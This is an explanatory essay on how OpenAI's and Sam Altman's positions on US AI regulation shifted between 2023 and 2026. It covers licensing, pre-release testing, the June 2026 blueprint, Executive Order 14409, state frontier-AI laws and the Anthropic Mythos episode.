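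| What triggers the duty | Developing or releasing a model above the threshold | Public release, or a new version that differs enough; periodic assessments also cover internal use |
| Who decides on release | A federal agency, through licences and tests that a model must pass | The developer, after a government evaluation |
| Sanctions | Loss of the licence | Unspecified "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules, and liability for severe harms |
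| Audits | Independent experts check whether a model meets safety thresholds | An independent auditor checks whether the company follows the rules and its own policy |
| State law | Not among the three rules Altman gave Kennedy | Congress preempts state laws on the same risks |

The 2026 blueprint kept much of the 2023 proposal. Both put the heaviest duties on a few leading companies, called for outside testing for dangerous abilities, and gave independent auditors a role. Neither set the threshold. The blueprint was more detailed than anything Altman gave the senators in 2023, and it included duties that were not among his three rules, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

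The 2026 proposal no longer gave the government the power to block a model's release. Altman had told Kennedy that a model would have to pass specific tests before deployment. The 2026 evaluation has no pass mark, so its results cannot keep a model off the market. He had also agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business. In 2026 OpenAI wanted penalties for companies that neglected their duties, but it did not say how large they should be. Releasing a model against CAISI's advice would not in itself be an offence.

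The blueprint also changed what audits would check. In 2023 Altman wanted experts to report how a model scored against a safety threshold. Under the blueprint, an auditor could find that a company had followed its own safety policy even if that policy was too weak. The technical assessments might reveal that weakness, but OpenAI wanted their findings to go to CAISI and did not ask for them to be published.

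### One model under three systems

Suppose a company finishes Kestrel, one of the most capable models in the world. With its safeguards removed, Kestrel can give expert help with making a biological weapon. The public version is meant to refuse, but government testers get past the safeguards in one attempt out of ten and judge them inadequate. The company disagrees and wants to release Kestrel anyway.

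Altman's 2023 proposal would have required the company to have a licence to develop Kestrel as well as to release it. If the agency set the tests, Kestrel would fail, and the company would have to strengthen the safeguards and try again. If it released the model anyway, it could lose its licence. This assumes the agency had already decided how often safeguards could fail, a question Altman left open in 2023. An agency that tolerated one failure in ten would have let Kestrel through.

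Under the 2026 blueprint, the company would have to submit Kestrel to CAISI. Suppose the law gives CAISI 60 days, and on day 50 it reports the failure rate and recommends better safeguards. The company could still release Kestrel unchanged, as long as it published CAISI's findings and its own response. Customers might then stay away, and if somebody used Kestrel to cause a disaster, a court could hold the company liable. Federal agencies could still use the model because CAISI had evaluated it.

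If CAISI is short of staff and has not finished evaluating Kestrel by day 60, the company may release it without penalty and has no CAISI findings to publish. But federal agencies cannot use Kestrel unless another body's evaluation counts as "recognized". Without one, the ban would exclude Kestrel because CAISI was too busy to test it, even though agencies could use a model whose safeguards CAISI had found inadequate.

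The voluntary federal scheme of June 2026 would let the company decline to submit Kestrel. If it took part, it would share the model up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott. The process Trump's order set up measures cyber abilities, so it might miss a biological danger, though CAISI could look for one under its own agreement with the company. Neither arrangement requires the company to fix the safeguards or tell the public about them.

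Officials might still pressure the company to hold Kestrel back, as they did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI opened that model to the public in July, after what it described as a green light from the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The voluntary scheme could therefore delay Kestrel for longer than the blueprint's fixed deadline would. The delay would be less predictable, though, because the company would have no published standard to meet, and an administration that liked the company might not ask for a delay. Officials could still apply this kind of pressure under the blueprint.

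### Criticisms of the blueprint

Fatima Faisal Khan, who wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's markup, pointed out that the missed-deadline rule makes the compulsory evaluation weakest when CAISI is busiest.

By a rough calculation, the centre could easily fall behind. In Altman's June interview with CNBC, the interviewer suggested that OpenAI was releasing a major model about every six weeks. At that pace, five companies would release more than 40 models a year, about as many as CAISI had evaluated in the two and a half years since its founding. Fewer would need evaluation, since the duty would cover only the most capable models and larger revisions. But compulsory evaluations might have to be more thorough than the voluntary ones.

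OpenAI's plan partly answers this by starting the duty only when CAISI was able to carry it out. Khan did not propose making developers wait indefinitely, and there is good reason not to. Whoever controlled CAISI's budget or staffing could then block releases by withholding money or staff, and an agency that lost two directors in four months might be late without anybody intending it. Congress could instead give CAISI a limited extension when it missed a deadline, or tie its funding to the number of models it had to test. An extension seems the better default. It would delay developers by a few weeks at most if Congress kept it short, and would give CAISI a chance to finish the most important evaluations.

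Khan also objected that the blueprint left many of its terms undefined. It would protect employees who reported "severe risks", but OpenAI did not say how severe a risk had to be. Nor did OpenAI define the "critical safety incidents" that companies would have to report. Congress had run into the same problem with a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

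OpenAI could fairly reply that it had offered principles and expected lawmakers and experts to work out the details. California's SB 53 was already in force, and Khan agreed that Congress could copy its definitions and penalties where the duties overlapped. That reply does not work for recursive self-improvement or loss of control, because there was no agreed way to measure either. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop methods for measuring recursive self-improvement with the companies. Khan thought this would give the industry more lasting influence than the statute itself, because whoever designs the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous.

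The missing definitions and methods matter more because of preemption. Congress can displace state laws as soon as it passes a bill, while standards, evaluation methods and a supply of qualified auditors might take years. Khan worried that companies would be free of the state rules before the federal ones worked. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", but a framework can be enacted long before anyone can enforce it. A bill could address this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working.

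The auditors might not be very independent, because the companies would choose and pay them. Khan doubted that there were enough qualified auditors and asked why the government should not do the work itself when there were only about five frontier developers, but allowed that a mix of government and private assessors could make sense if the number of models grew. Government assessment might well be quicker to set up, but it would add to the work of an agency that was already short of staff.

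Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI blog, was much more positive. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he called the blueprint "a highly reasonable document" that had exceeded his expectations. He thought it was hard to argue against a compulsory, time-limited evaluation that did not block release by itself, and he expected the results to help the companies. He also strongly agreed that CAISI should do the testing and that the NSA should not accumulate too much power.

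Mowshowitz was less troubled than Khan by the lack of a veto. If an evaluation found something alarming enough, he expected the national security agencies and the White House to act even if no statute required it, and the leading companies to cooperate. This is plausible after what happened with GPT-5.6, but less reassuring for a model like Kestrel, whose safeguards are inadequate but whose dangers might not alarm senior officials. Officials may also pay little attention to the tests. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested one model days before it went offline, and that its evaluations had apparently had little influence on the decision.

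Mowshowitz worried mainly about enforcement and preemption. He thought fines of a million dollars would be far too small, and that even billion-dollar fines would probably not be enough on their own. He also worried that the federal government might not enforce the law, or might enforce it only against companies it disliked. He considered the state laws weak compromises already, and expected Congress to weaken them further. If preemption covered all frontier risks, states could not step in later, and Congress might treat the problem as solved and never return to it. He would consider a deal along the blueprint's lines, but thought people worried about AI risk should walk away if its terms kept getting worse.

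## When did his position change?

Altman publicly gave up on a licensing agency more than a year before he went to Washington to oppose release approvals. When an interviewer at the TED conference in April 2025 reminded him of his proposal to the Senate, Altman said he had since learned more about how government works and no longer thought it was quite the right proposal, though he still believed that very advanced models needed outside safety testing. The following month he told a Senate committee that a heavy-handed approval process for AI would be "disastrous".

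In 2025 OpenAI wanted testing to stay voluntary, but in June 2026 it asked Congress to make testing compulsory. The table lists the main statements by speaker and subject.

| Date | Speaker | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI | EU rules | General-purpose models such as GPT-3 are not high-risk in themselves |
| May 2023 | Altman | Licensing and testing | A federal agency should license powerful models, and they should pass tests before release |
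| June 2023 | Altman | Licensing | OpenAI supports licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | State law | California should not pass SB 1047; rules should be federal |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Testing and state law | Government and companies should work together voluntarily, and Congress should preempt state laws |
| April 2025 | Altman | Licensing and testing | A licensing agency is not quite the right proposal, but advanced models need outside testing |
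| May 2025 | Altman | Release approval, testing and state law | Heavy-handed approval would be disastrous; testing should be voluntary, under one light federal framework |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Testing and state law | Companies that volunteer for testing should be exempt from state frontier safety laws |
| April 2026 | Altman | General principles | OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments before going further |
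| June 2026 | OpenAI | Testing, release approval and state law | Testing should be compulsory, without a government veto, and Congress should preempt state laws |

### What OpenAI wanted from the European Union

OpenAI was lobbying to weaken AI rules in Brussels before Altman asked for strict ones in Washington. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which set demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). The company conceded that people could use the model in high-risk ways.

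The paper became public on 20 June 2023, five weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, when TIME published Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Perrigo contrasted the lobbying with OpenAI's public calls for stronger guardrails. The contrast is real, but the two positions were compatible on GPT-3, because Altman had told the Senate that he did not want licences for the models of 2023, and GPT-3 was older and weaker than those.

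OpenAI's reasoning in Brussels is harder to reconcile with Altman's Senate testimony. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, the company argued that being capable of a high-risk use did not make a system high-risk. Christina Montgomery of IBM gave the Senate a similar view, that governments should regulate uses and not the technology. Altman told the same senators that the law should apply to models based on what they could do. Perhaps he would have said that some abilities, such as helping to create a biological agent, are dangerous enough to regulate whatever the developer intends, while an ability to sort job applications is not. That distinction is reasonable, but he did not make it in his testimony.

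The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 included changes that OpenAI had proposed. It is hard to say how much the company's own lobbying achieved, because Microsoft and Google had also argued that the burden should fall on businesses that apply AI to risky purposes. According to International Business Times, a European Commission source who knew about a meeting with OpenAI said officials came away thinking that the company feared "overregulation". The source complained that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Altman later said he was afraid of rules going too far, a worry his company had held since before the licensing proposal.

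### The letter against SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was much milder than a licensing requirement because developers would not have needed official approval to release a model. They would have had to be able to shut their systems down, take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe and give the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, NDTV reported. Companies that broke the rules could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties.

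On 21 August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) said it had been clear that it supported federal regulation that balanced AI's benefits and risks and kept the United States in the lead. Kwon argued that only a "clear federal framework" would preserve that lead, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He also warned of "broad and significant" implications for American competitiveness, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024), and raised national security concerns, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

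Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of his bill. If so, OpenAI objected mainly to which government was making the rules. There is a decent case for leaving some of the rules to Washington, since a state has no access to classified information about weapons and a developer would struggle with many versions of the same duty. But a duty to take reasonable care would burden a developer about as much under federal law as under one state's law, so OpenAI needed to criticise the bill's requirements to support its argument about innovation.

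Opposing SB 1047 was consistent with Altman's Senate testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency, not a Californian one. OpenAI's later requests to the federal government are a better test of whether it still wanted strong federal rules. In a March 2025 submission on the White House's planned AI policy, the company proposed a voluntary partnership between government and industry and preemption of state laws. This would have removed the state rules without replacing them with any federal duty.

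A critic who writes as jeanne-s calls OpenAI's preference for better regulation elsewhere "unfalsifiable", because the company can find fault with any actual proposal and praise one that nobody has made. This criticism fits the March 2025 submission well but the June 2026 blueprint less well, because by then OpenAI was asking Congress for specific duties that would bind the company.

### The Senate Commerce hearing of 8 May 2025

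Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. He testified with Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The subject was competition with China, and much of the three-hour hearing was about electricity, chips and building permits.

The chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened by attacking regulation. He wanted Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the internet in the 1990s. He blamed heavy rules for Europe's weak technology industry, and said that many in the AI industry had "foolishly" supported a softer version of President Biden's approach. Two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for something much stronger than that. Now he said Cruz had inspired him to put aside his script. He also said, "I do not want to live in Europe either," according to the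 official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

Later, in the exchange that made news, Cruz described SB 1047 as a plan for a Californian "DMV for AI model registration", referring to the state offices that register cars. He said it had been overwhelmingly defeated, though the legislature had passed the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it. He then asked how harmful it would be to the race for AI if America followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

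Reports of this answer varied. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, wrote that Altman had rejected proposals requiring developers to vet their systems before release. That overstates his answer, because Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman said nothing against testing. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who was more accurate. He said that Altman had called a requirement for government approval disastrous, but left out the words "heavy handed".

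Those words matter a little because someone who favoured a quick and careful approval process could still think a clumsy one would be a disaster. Altman could have drawn that distinction, but nothing in his other answers suggests that he wanted to. Smith, who agreed with him, warned against "preapproval requirements" in general.

Altman explained the word by saying that good models need computing power, algorithms and data, and that the United States would lose influence if its companies could not get them. He worried about rules on training data, whether the country could manufacture enough chips, and technical standards that came too early. He came closest to discussing approvals when he said that if the law prevented American companies from building the products people wanted, people would use somebody else's.

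He was more specific with Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, who asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI had an in-joke about launching a great new feature that was "not available in the EU", because of the long process before a model could be released there. He said Europeans could end up consistently months behind everybody else. Any rule that delays releases has this drawback, but Altman did not say which law was responsible. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming later blamed the GDPR, which protects personal data and does not set up a process for approving AI models. The delays are therefore some evidence about European regulation in general, but not much about what a licensing agency would do.

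Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, followed Cruz and tried to narrow the disagreement. He said he did not think anybody, even on his side of the committee, was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether Altman was saying that self-regulation was enough for the moment. Altman said no. He said that some policy was good but that it could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of that "as I have learned more about how the world works." This was the closest he came at the hearing to saying that he had changed his mind, though he gave no example of what he had learned. His explanation resembles the reason he had given at TED.

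He then said that people want products that are generally safe, and compared AI to flying, where passengers don't do the safety testing themselves. The comparison doesn't help his case much, since passengers can trust a new type of airliner partly because the government must certify it before airlines can use it. Altman himself had used air travel to defend licensing in June 2023.

No senator asked Altman about the 2023 proposal. Schatz brought up his earlier testimony in a written question afterwards, but only what he had said about OpenAI's corporate structure. In his opening remarks, Altman said that ChatGPT had been a curiosity at the time of his previous visit and that more than 500 million people now used it every week. Fortune (2025) and Lima-Strong both pointed out the contrast with 2023. Wildeford's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the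 mood in Washington.

The change is odder given what Altman expected of AI. In 2023 he wanted licensing as AGI approached, though he did not know when that would be. In his prepared statement for the 2025 hearing, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He still expected AGI to create new risks and wrote that it would not reach its full potential unless it was safe. By his 2023 reasoning, the time for a licensing system was getting close. He may have decided that licensing would not work or that the danger was smaller than he had thought, but he did not tell the committee either of these things.

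### What he still supported in May 2025

Altman told Tim Sheehy of Montana that there would "of course" be rules and some guardrails, and agreed with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that regulation should depend on risk. When Lummis asked about state laws, he said that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be very difficult and that he wanted one federal framework with a light touch. Cruz ended by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period", during which states could not issue comprehensive AI rules, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that a single federal approach "sounds great".

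Altman supported voluntary testing. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked him whether voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders could help confirm a company's own results. Altman said external testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found many things to improve. In written answers after the hearing, he called the company's work with the AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) a good model for a "voluntary partnership" with government.

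Altman was less enthusiastic about official standards. Maria Cantwell of Washington asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards for AI. Three said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He later said he would accept a government body adopting standards once the industry had worked out what they should be. He was more supportive in writing, suggesting that NIST could improve the science of evaluating models, give companies a common vocabulary for safety and help harmonise different countries' rules.

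One written answer shows how far Altman had moved from regulating models by their dangerous abilities. In 2023 the ability to manipulate people was one of his two examples of what should make a model need a licence. In 2025 Roger Wicker, a Republican from Mississippi, reminded him that he expected AI to become superhumanly persuasive well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Wicker asked whether the law should ban superhuman persuasion, and what OpenAI was doing to prevent it. Altman replied that OpenAI's systems had robust guardrails and that its models did not "have an agenda". He did not say whether a ban would be a good idea or suggest any other rule.

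Schatz also asked in writing whether OpenAI still stood by the voluntary safety commitments it had made under Biden. Altman answered only that the company continued to prioritise safe, secure and transparent AI. He was more direct about similar promises that companies had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, saying OpenAI remained committed to fulfilling them.

### From voluntary to compulsory testing

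Five months later, OpenAI set out the voluntary approach in a detailed request. On 27 October 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Michael Kratsios at the White House science office. Most of the letter was about electricity, and its main proposal was to build 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. In a section on national security, Lehane (2025) asked the government to encourage more companies to work with CAISI by protecting those that did from state laws on the safety and security of frontier models.

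The offer was attractive to a government that wanted more testing but did not want to require it. Companies would volunteer to get the exemption, and CAISI would learn more about their models. But the exemption would depend on taking part, and Lehane did not propose making it depend on the results too. As he described it, a company could get a worrying result, release the model anyway and still be exempt from the state rules. A company that refused testing would lose only the exemption.

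Lehane wrote that federal regulations "should not outpace consensus-based standards", which is close to what Altman had told Cruz about standards coming too early. He wanted any future federal rules to set goals without dictating methods, protect companies that followed recognised standards, and expire unless renewed. He also wanted CAISI to have enough staff and technical resources, to be the government's single "front door" for AI companies, and to report every year on its testing. Technically sensitive information that companies gave it voluntarily would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

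The June 2026 blueprint kept much of this, including the stronger CAISI and preemption, but would eventually make taking part in testing a legal duty. The company therefore moved towards supporting more regulation between October 2025 and June 2026, so it did not simply retreat from regulation after 2023.

OpenAI also changed its view of state laws, and by June 2026 it was using them as models for federal duties. According to jeanne-s, SB 1047 had included outside audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and in 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for all three. The company may have found the newer versions better drafted, or decided that some such rules were coming anyway. But the state bills it supported did not always make the rules stricter. In 2026 it also backed SB 3444, a state bill that jeanne-s describes as designed to protect AI companies from liability if their systems cause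 critical harm.

### Altman's principles of April 2026

Altman (2026) set out his general views in *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, about five weeks before his trip to Washington. He listed five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He wrote that democratic processes, and not just AI companies, should settle the key decisions about AI, but he did not say which decisions he meant or propose a licence, a regulator or a government test.

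His treatment of biological risk had changed since 2023, when he gave it as a reason to regulate a model. In the principles he wrote that extremely capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that society would need countermeasures that worked against any pathogen. Such defences would be useful whether or not governments licensed models, since a dangerous model might come from abroad or from somebody who ignored the law. But they serve a different purpose from a licence, which is meant to keep the model from reaching the wrong people.

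He presented this as an extension of iterative deployment, which he called one of the most important things OpenAI had worked out. He said the company discovered it after hesitating to release GPT-2, an early language model, over worries that proved misplaced. The example shows that a developer can be too cautious about a weak model, but it is a less useful guide to models that Altman himself expected could help someone make a pathogen.

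In one passage, Altman went further than he had at the 2025 hearing. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AI developers to make sure they had solved serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That sounds like agreeing to a pause, and might even involve a government's consent. But he didn't say who would decide whether a problem was serious or had been solved. If OpenAI made those decisions, this would be a promise of restraint rather than a form of regulation.

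### What happened to each part of the 2023 proposal

The plan Altman gave Senator Kennedy had three parts, which disappeared at different times. The agency with power to revoke licences went first, and was already missing from his written answers of June 2023. He disowned the agency idea at TED in April 2025, so he had changed his mind by then, and he may have done so well before anyone asked him.

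The second part, a requirement that models pass tests before release, had given way to voluntary testing by May 2025. The June 2026 blueprint made testing compulsory again but did not require models to pass. The proposal for independent audits changed less. Lehane's October 2025 letter asked that any new federal rules rely on accredited outside assessors, and the blueprint kept audits, though for a narrower purpose.

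His views on an international body seem to have changed least. He cited the IAEA as a precedent in both May 2023 and June 2026, but in 2026 he did not say whether an international body should still be able to restrict a release.

Altman withdrew the licensing proposal in public, but in a brief reply to an interviewer. He did not tell the Senate, which had heard the original proposal, that he no longer supported it. He also did not mention the change in the April 2026 principles, where he promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles changed.

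## What changed in Washington between 2023 and 2026?

Altman gave up on a licensing agency in April 2025, three months after Donald Trump, who wanted fewer AI rules, returned to office. By the time Altman went to lobby Congress in June 2026, opinion in Washington had shifted back toward regulation. That spring, Anthropic announced a model so good at finding software flaws that one of Trump's senior advisers wanted AI models to be proven safe before release, as drugs are.

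### The licensing framework and the Biden order

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to register its models, test them before release and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could also audit the company.

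The senators gave GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as an example of a model their framework would cover. The framework would therefore have applied to OpenAI's existing business. Altman had told Hirono that he did not want licensing for the models of the day, and his scheme would have covered only stronger ones. The senators' framework was only an outline, and Congress never turned it into law.

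President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the government about their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

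The order gave officials no power to stop a release, and a general licensing system would have needed a law from Congress.

### Speed, China and the fight over state laws

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never made the reporting duty permanent, so he could end it without new legislation. Three days later Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July with three more executive orders, according to PPC Land (2026). The plan treated AI as a race that the United States had to win, and directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal money. Although the administration objected to binding rules, the plan kept CAISI testing frontier models for national security risks.

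Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the 2025 budget package. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have displaced every state law aimed specifically at AI and put "essentially nothing" in its place. Supporters of the moratorium cut it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

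Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Late in 2025 he signed an order calling for a task force to sue states whose laws did not fit a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so companies still had to comply with those laws unless the task force won in court. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws.

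By then there were more state laws to preempt. California's SB 53 was in force, New York had enacted the RAISE Act, and the Illinois legislature would soon pass SB 315, which awaited the governor's signature in early June. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most of the duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

Under each of them, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains what level of catastrophic risk the company considers too high, how it reduces that risk, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model that includes its risk assessments.

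The Future of Privacy Forum found that the laws differ mostly in the details. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states can fine it up to $3 million for a repeat violation. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers and require companies to provide an anonymous way to report them. Illinois also requires an independent audit.

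None of these laws requires state approval before a model is released, so OpenAI could use them as the basis for a federal law without accepting a government veto.

They also do little to ensure that a company's safety work is good. Bullock notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework that describes its practices in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to make the company provide more detail. He expects a similar problem with audits in Illinois. The developer pays the auditor, and the law requires only "generally accepted" standards for a kind of audit that barely exists yet, so auditors may compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

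### How Mythos reopened the question

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said it would not release the model to the public for now. Earlier models could find weaknesses in software but had trouble working out whether an attacker could exploit them. Mythos could do both, and could combine several previously unknown flaws into one attack. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws.

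O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. Anthropic let only selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies, use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. The White House opposed a plan to add another 70 organisations, partly on national security grounds. On 2 June Anthropic said it had added 150.

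In 2023 Altman had asked senators to prepare for models that nobody had built, whereas Mythos already existed and software companies could check the flaws it found. Anthropic had chosen to hold the model back, but no law required it to. The decision depended on the developer's judgement, and a competitor with a similar model might have released it. Semafor reported that the model "sent shockwaves" through Capitol Hill, where policymakers were also worried about recursive self-improvement.

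The administration also wanted to avoid political blame for a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack and was interested in what such models could do for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026).

Any review of Mythos would be awkward, because it would give officials some influence over Anthropic, which the administration was fighting in court. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

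### The May debate and the 90-day draft

At the start of May, officials had not agreed on how much power a review should give them. Some wanted the government to see new models before release but not be able to block them. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). That would amount to release approval, though the president he advised had spent the previous year removing AI rules.

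Critics of regulation reacted quickly. Lyons (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, called the possible approval process a "stunning reversal" that would do little for security and significant harm to innovation and competition. Lawfare discussed the plans with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and covered why the executive branch lacked clear authority to make vetting compulsory. If the executive branch lacked that authority, a lasting approval system would need a law, and a company that wanted to prevent one had good reason to lobby Congress.

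The draft order the White House circulated later that month was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to their models for "up to 90 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners. PPC Land quotes the draft's clause against licensing, which was unchanged in the order Trump later signed.

On Thursday 21 May, hours before the planned ceremony, Trump postponed the signing. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and feared it would hurt American companies competing with China. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly objected to the draft. The reported concerns included that the 90-day window might delay products. SiliconANGLE added that Altman was among the executives who had said they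 could not attend, and that the poor turnout reportedly contributed to the postponement.

The draft Trump dropped in May was stricter in the sense that it allowed a longer review, but that review was still voluntary. OpenAI reportedly supported the 90-day version, so it seems to have been willing to accept a voluntary review up to three times as long as the one Trump eventually approved.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

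Trump signed the revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on Tuesday 2 June, without a ceremony. Much of it is about defending government computers and critical infrastructure from attack. One section covers the review of frontier models.

The review covers models with advanced cyber abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the process together, but the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. A developer may ask about a model during development. If the model is covered, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the trusted partners who get access next.

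The 30 days come before the release to those partners, though several news reports, including O'Brien's, described them as coming before public release. The difference could be large for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic was still restricting to its partners almost two months after announcing it. The government and the partners could both have had the model long before the public did.

The order did not name CAISI. It gave the Commerce Secretary a consulting role, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the reviews might still build on CAISI's existing evaluations, since much of the government's technical expertise was there. But the order did not guarantee CAISI any part in the reviews, which helps explain why OpenAI lobbied to put CAISI in charge.

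Responses to the order showed how much the debate had changed. The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order imperfect but a step in the right direction, and praised the White House for describing the process as voluntary. He also told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion was dangerous, because the government could use it against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

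Other critics said the order was too weak. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, asked Congress to make the review mandatory, California Insider reported. The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, that the review might be too short to find the risks, and that the order provided no new money. The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework but did not disclose its contents (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

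The order's clause against licensing gave developers limited protection. It restricts only what officials can do under that section, and another section preserves officials' existing legal powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions after 18 days of private negotiation, according to a letter from five Democratic senators published by the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (2026).

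Bullock called the episode a "de facto licensing regime" imposed without due process. The senators did not dispute that the danger might have been real, but wanted Congress and the administration to agree on public rules. All of this happened after Altman's visit, so it cannot explain his request, but it does show that rejecting a formal approval law would not necessarily leave release decisions to the developer.

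### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June, the day after Altman's meetings on Capitol Hill, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that covered much more than Trump's order. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would preempt state laws. Trahan agreed, and wrote that Mythos had motivated her, according to Bullock. The sponsors asked for comments before formally introducing the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

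The proposed *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years to fund it. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as they do under the state laws. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

They also wanted to create a licence, but for auditors. Every six months, a large developer would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI to check whether it had followed the rules and whether its safeguards were good enough. Under the draft, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. CAISI would have to withdraw an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to fall short.

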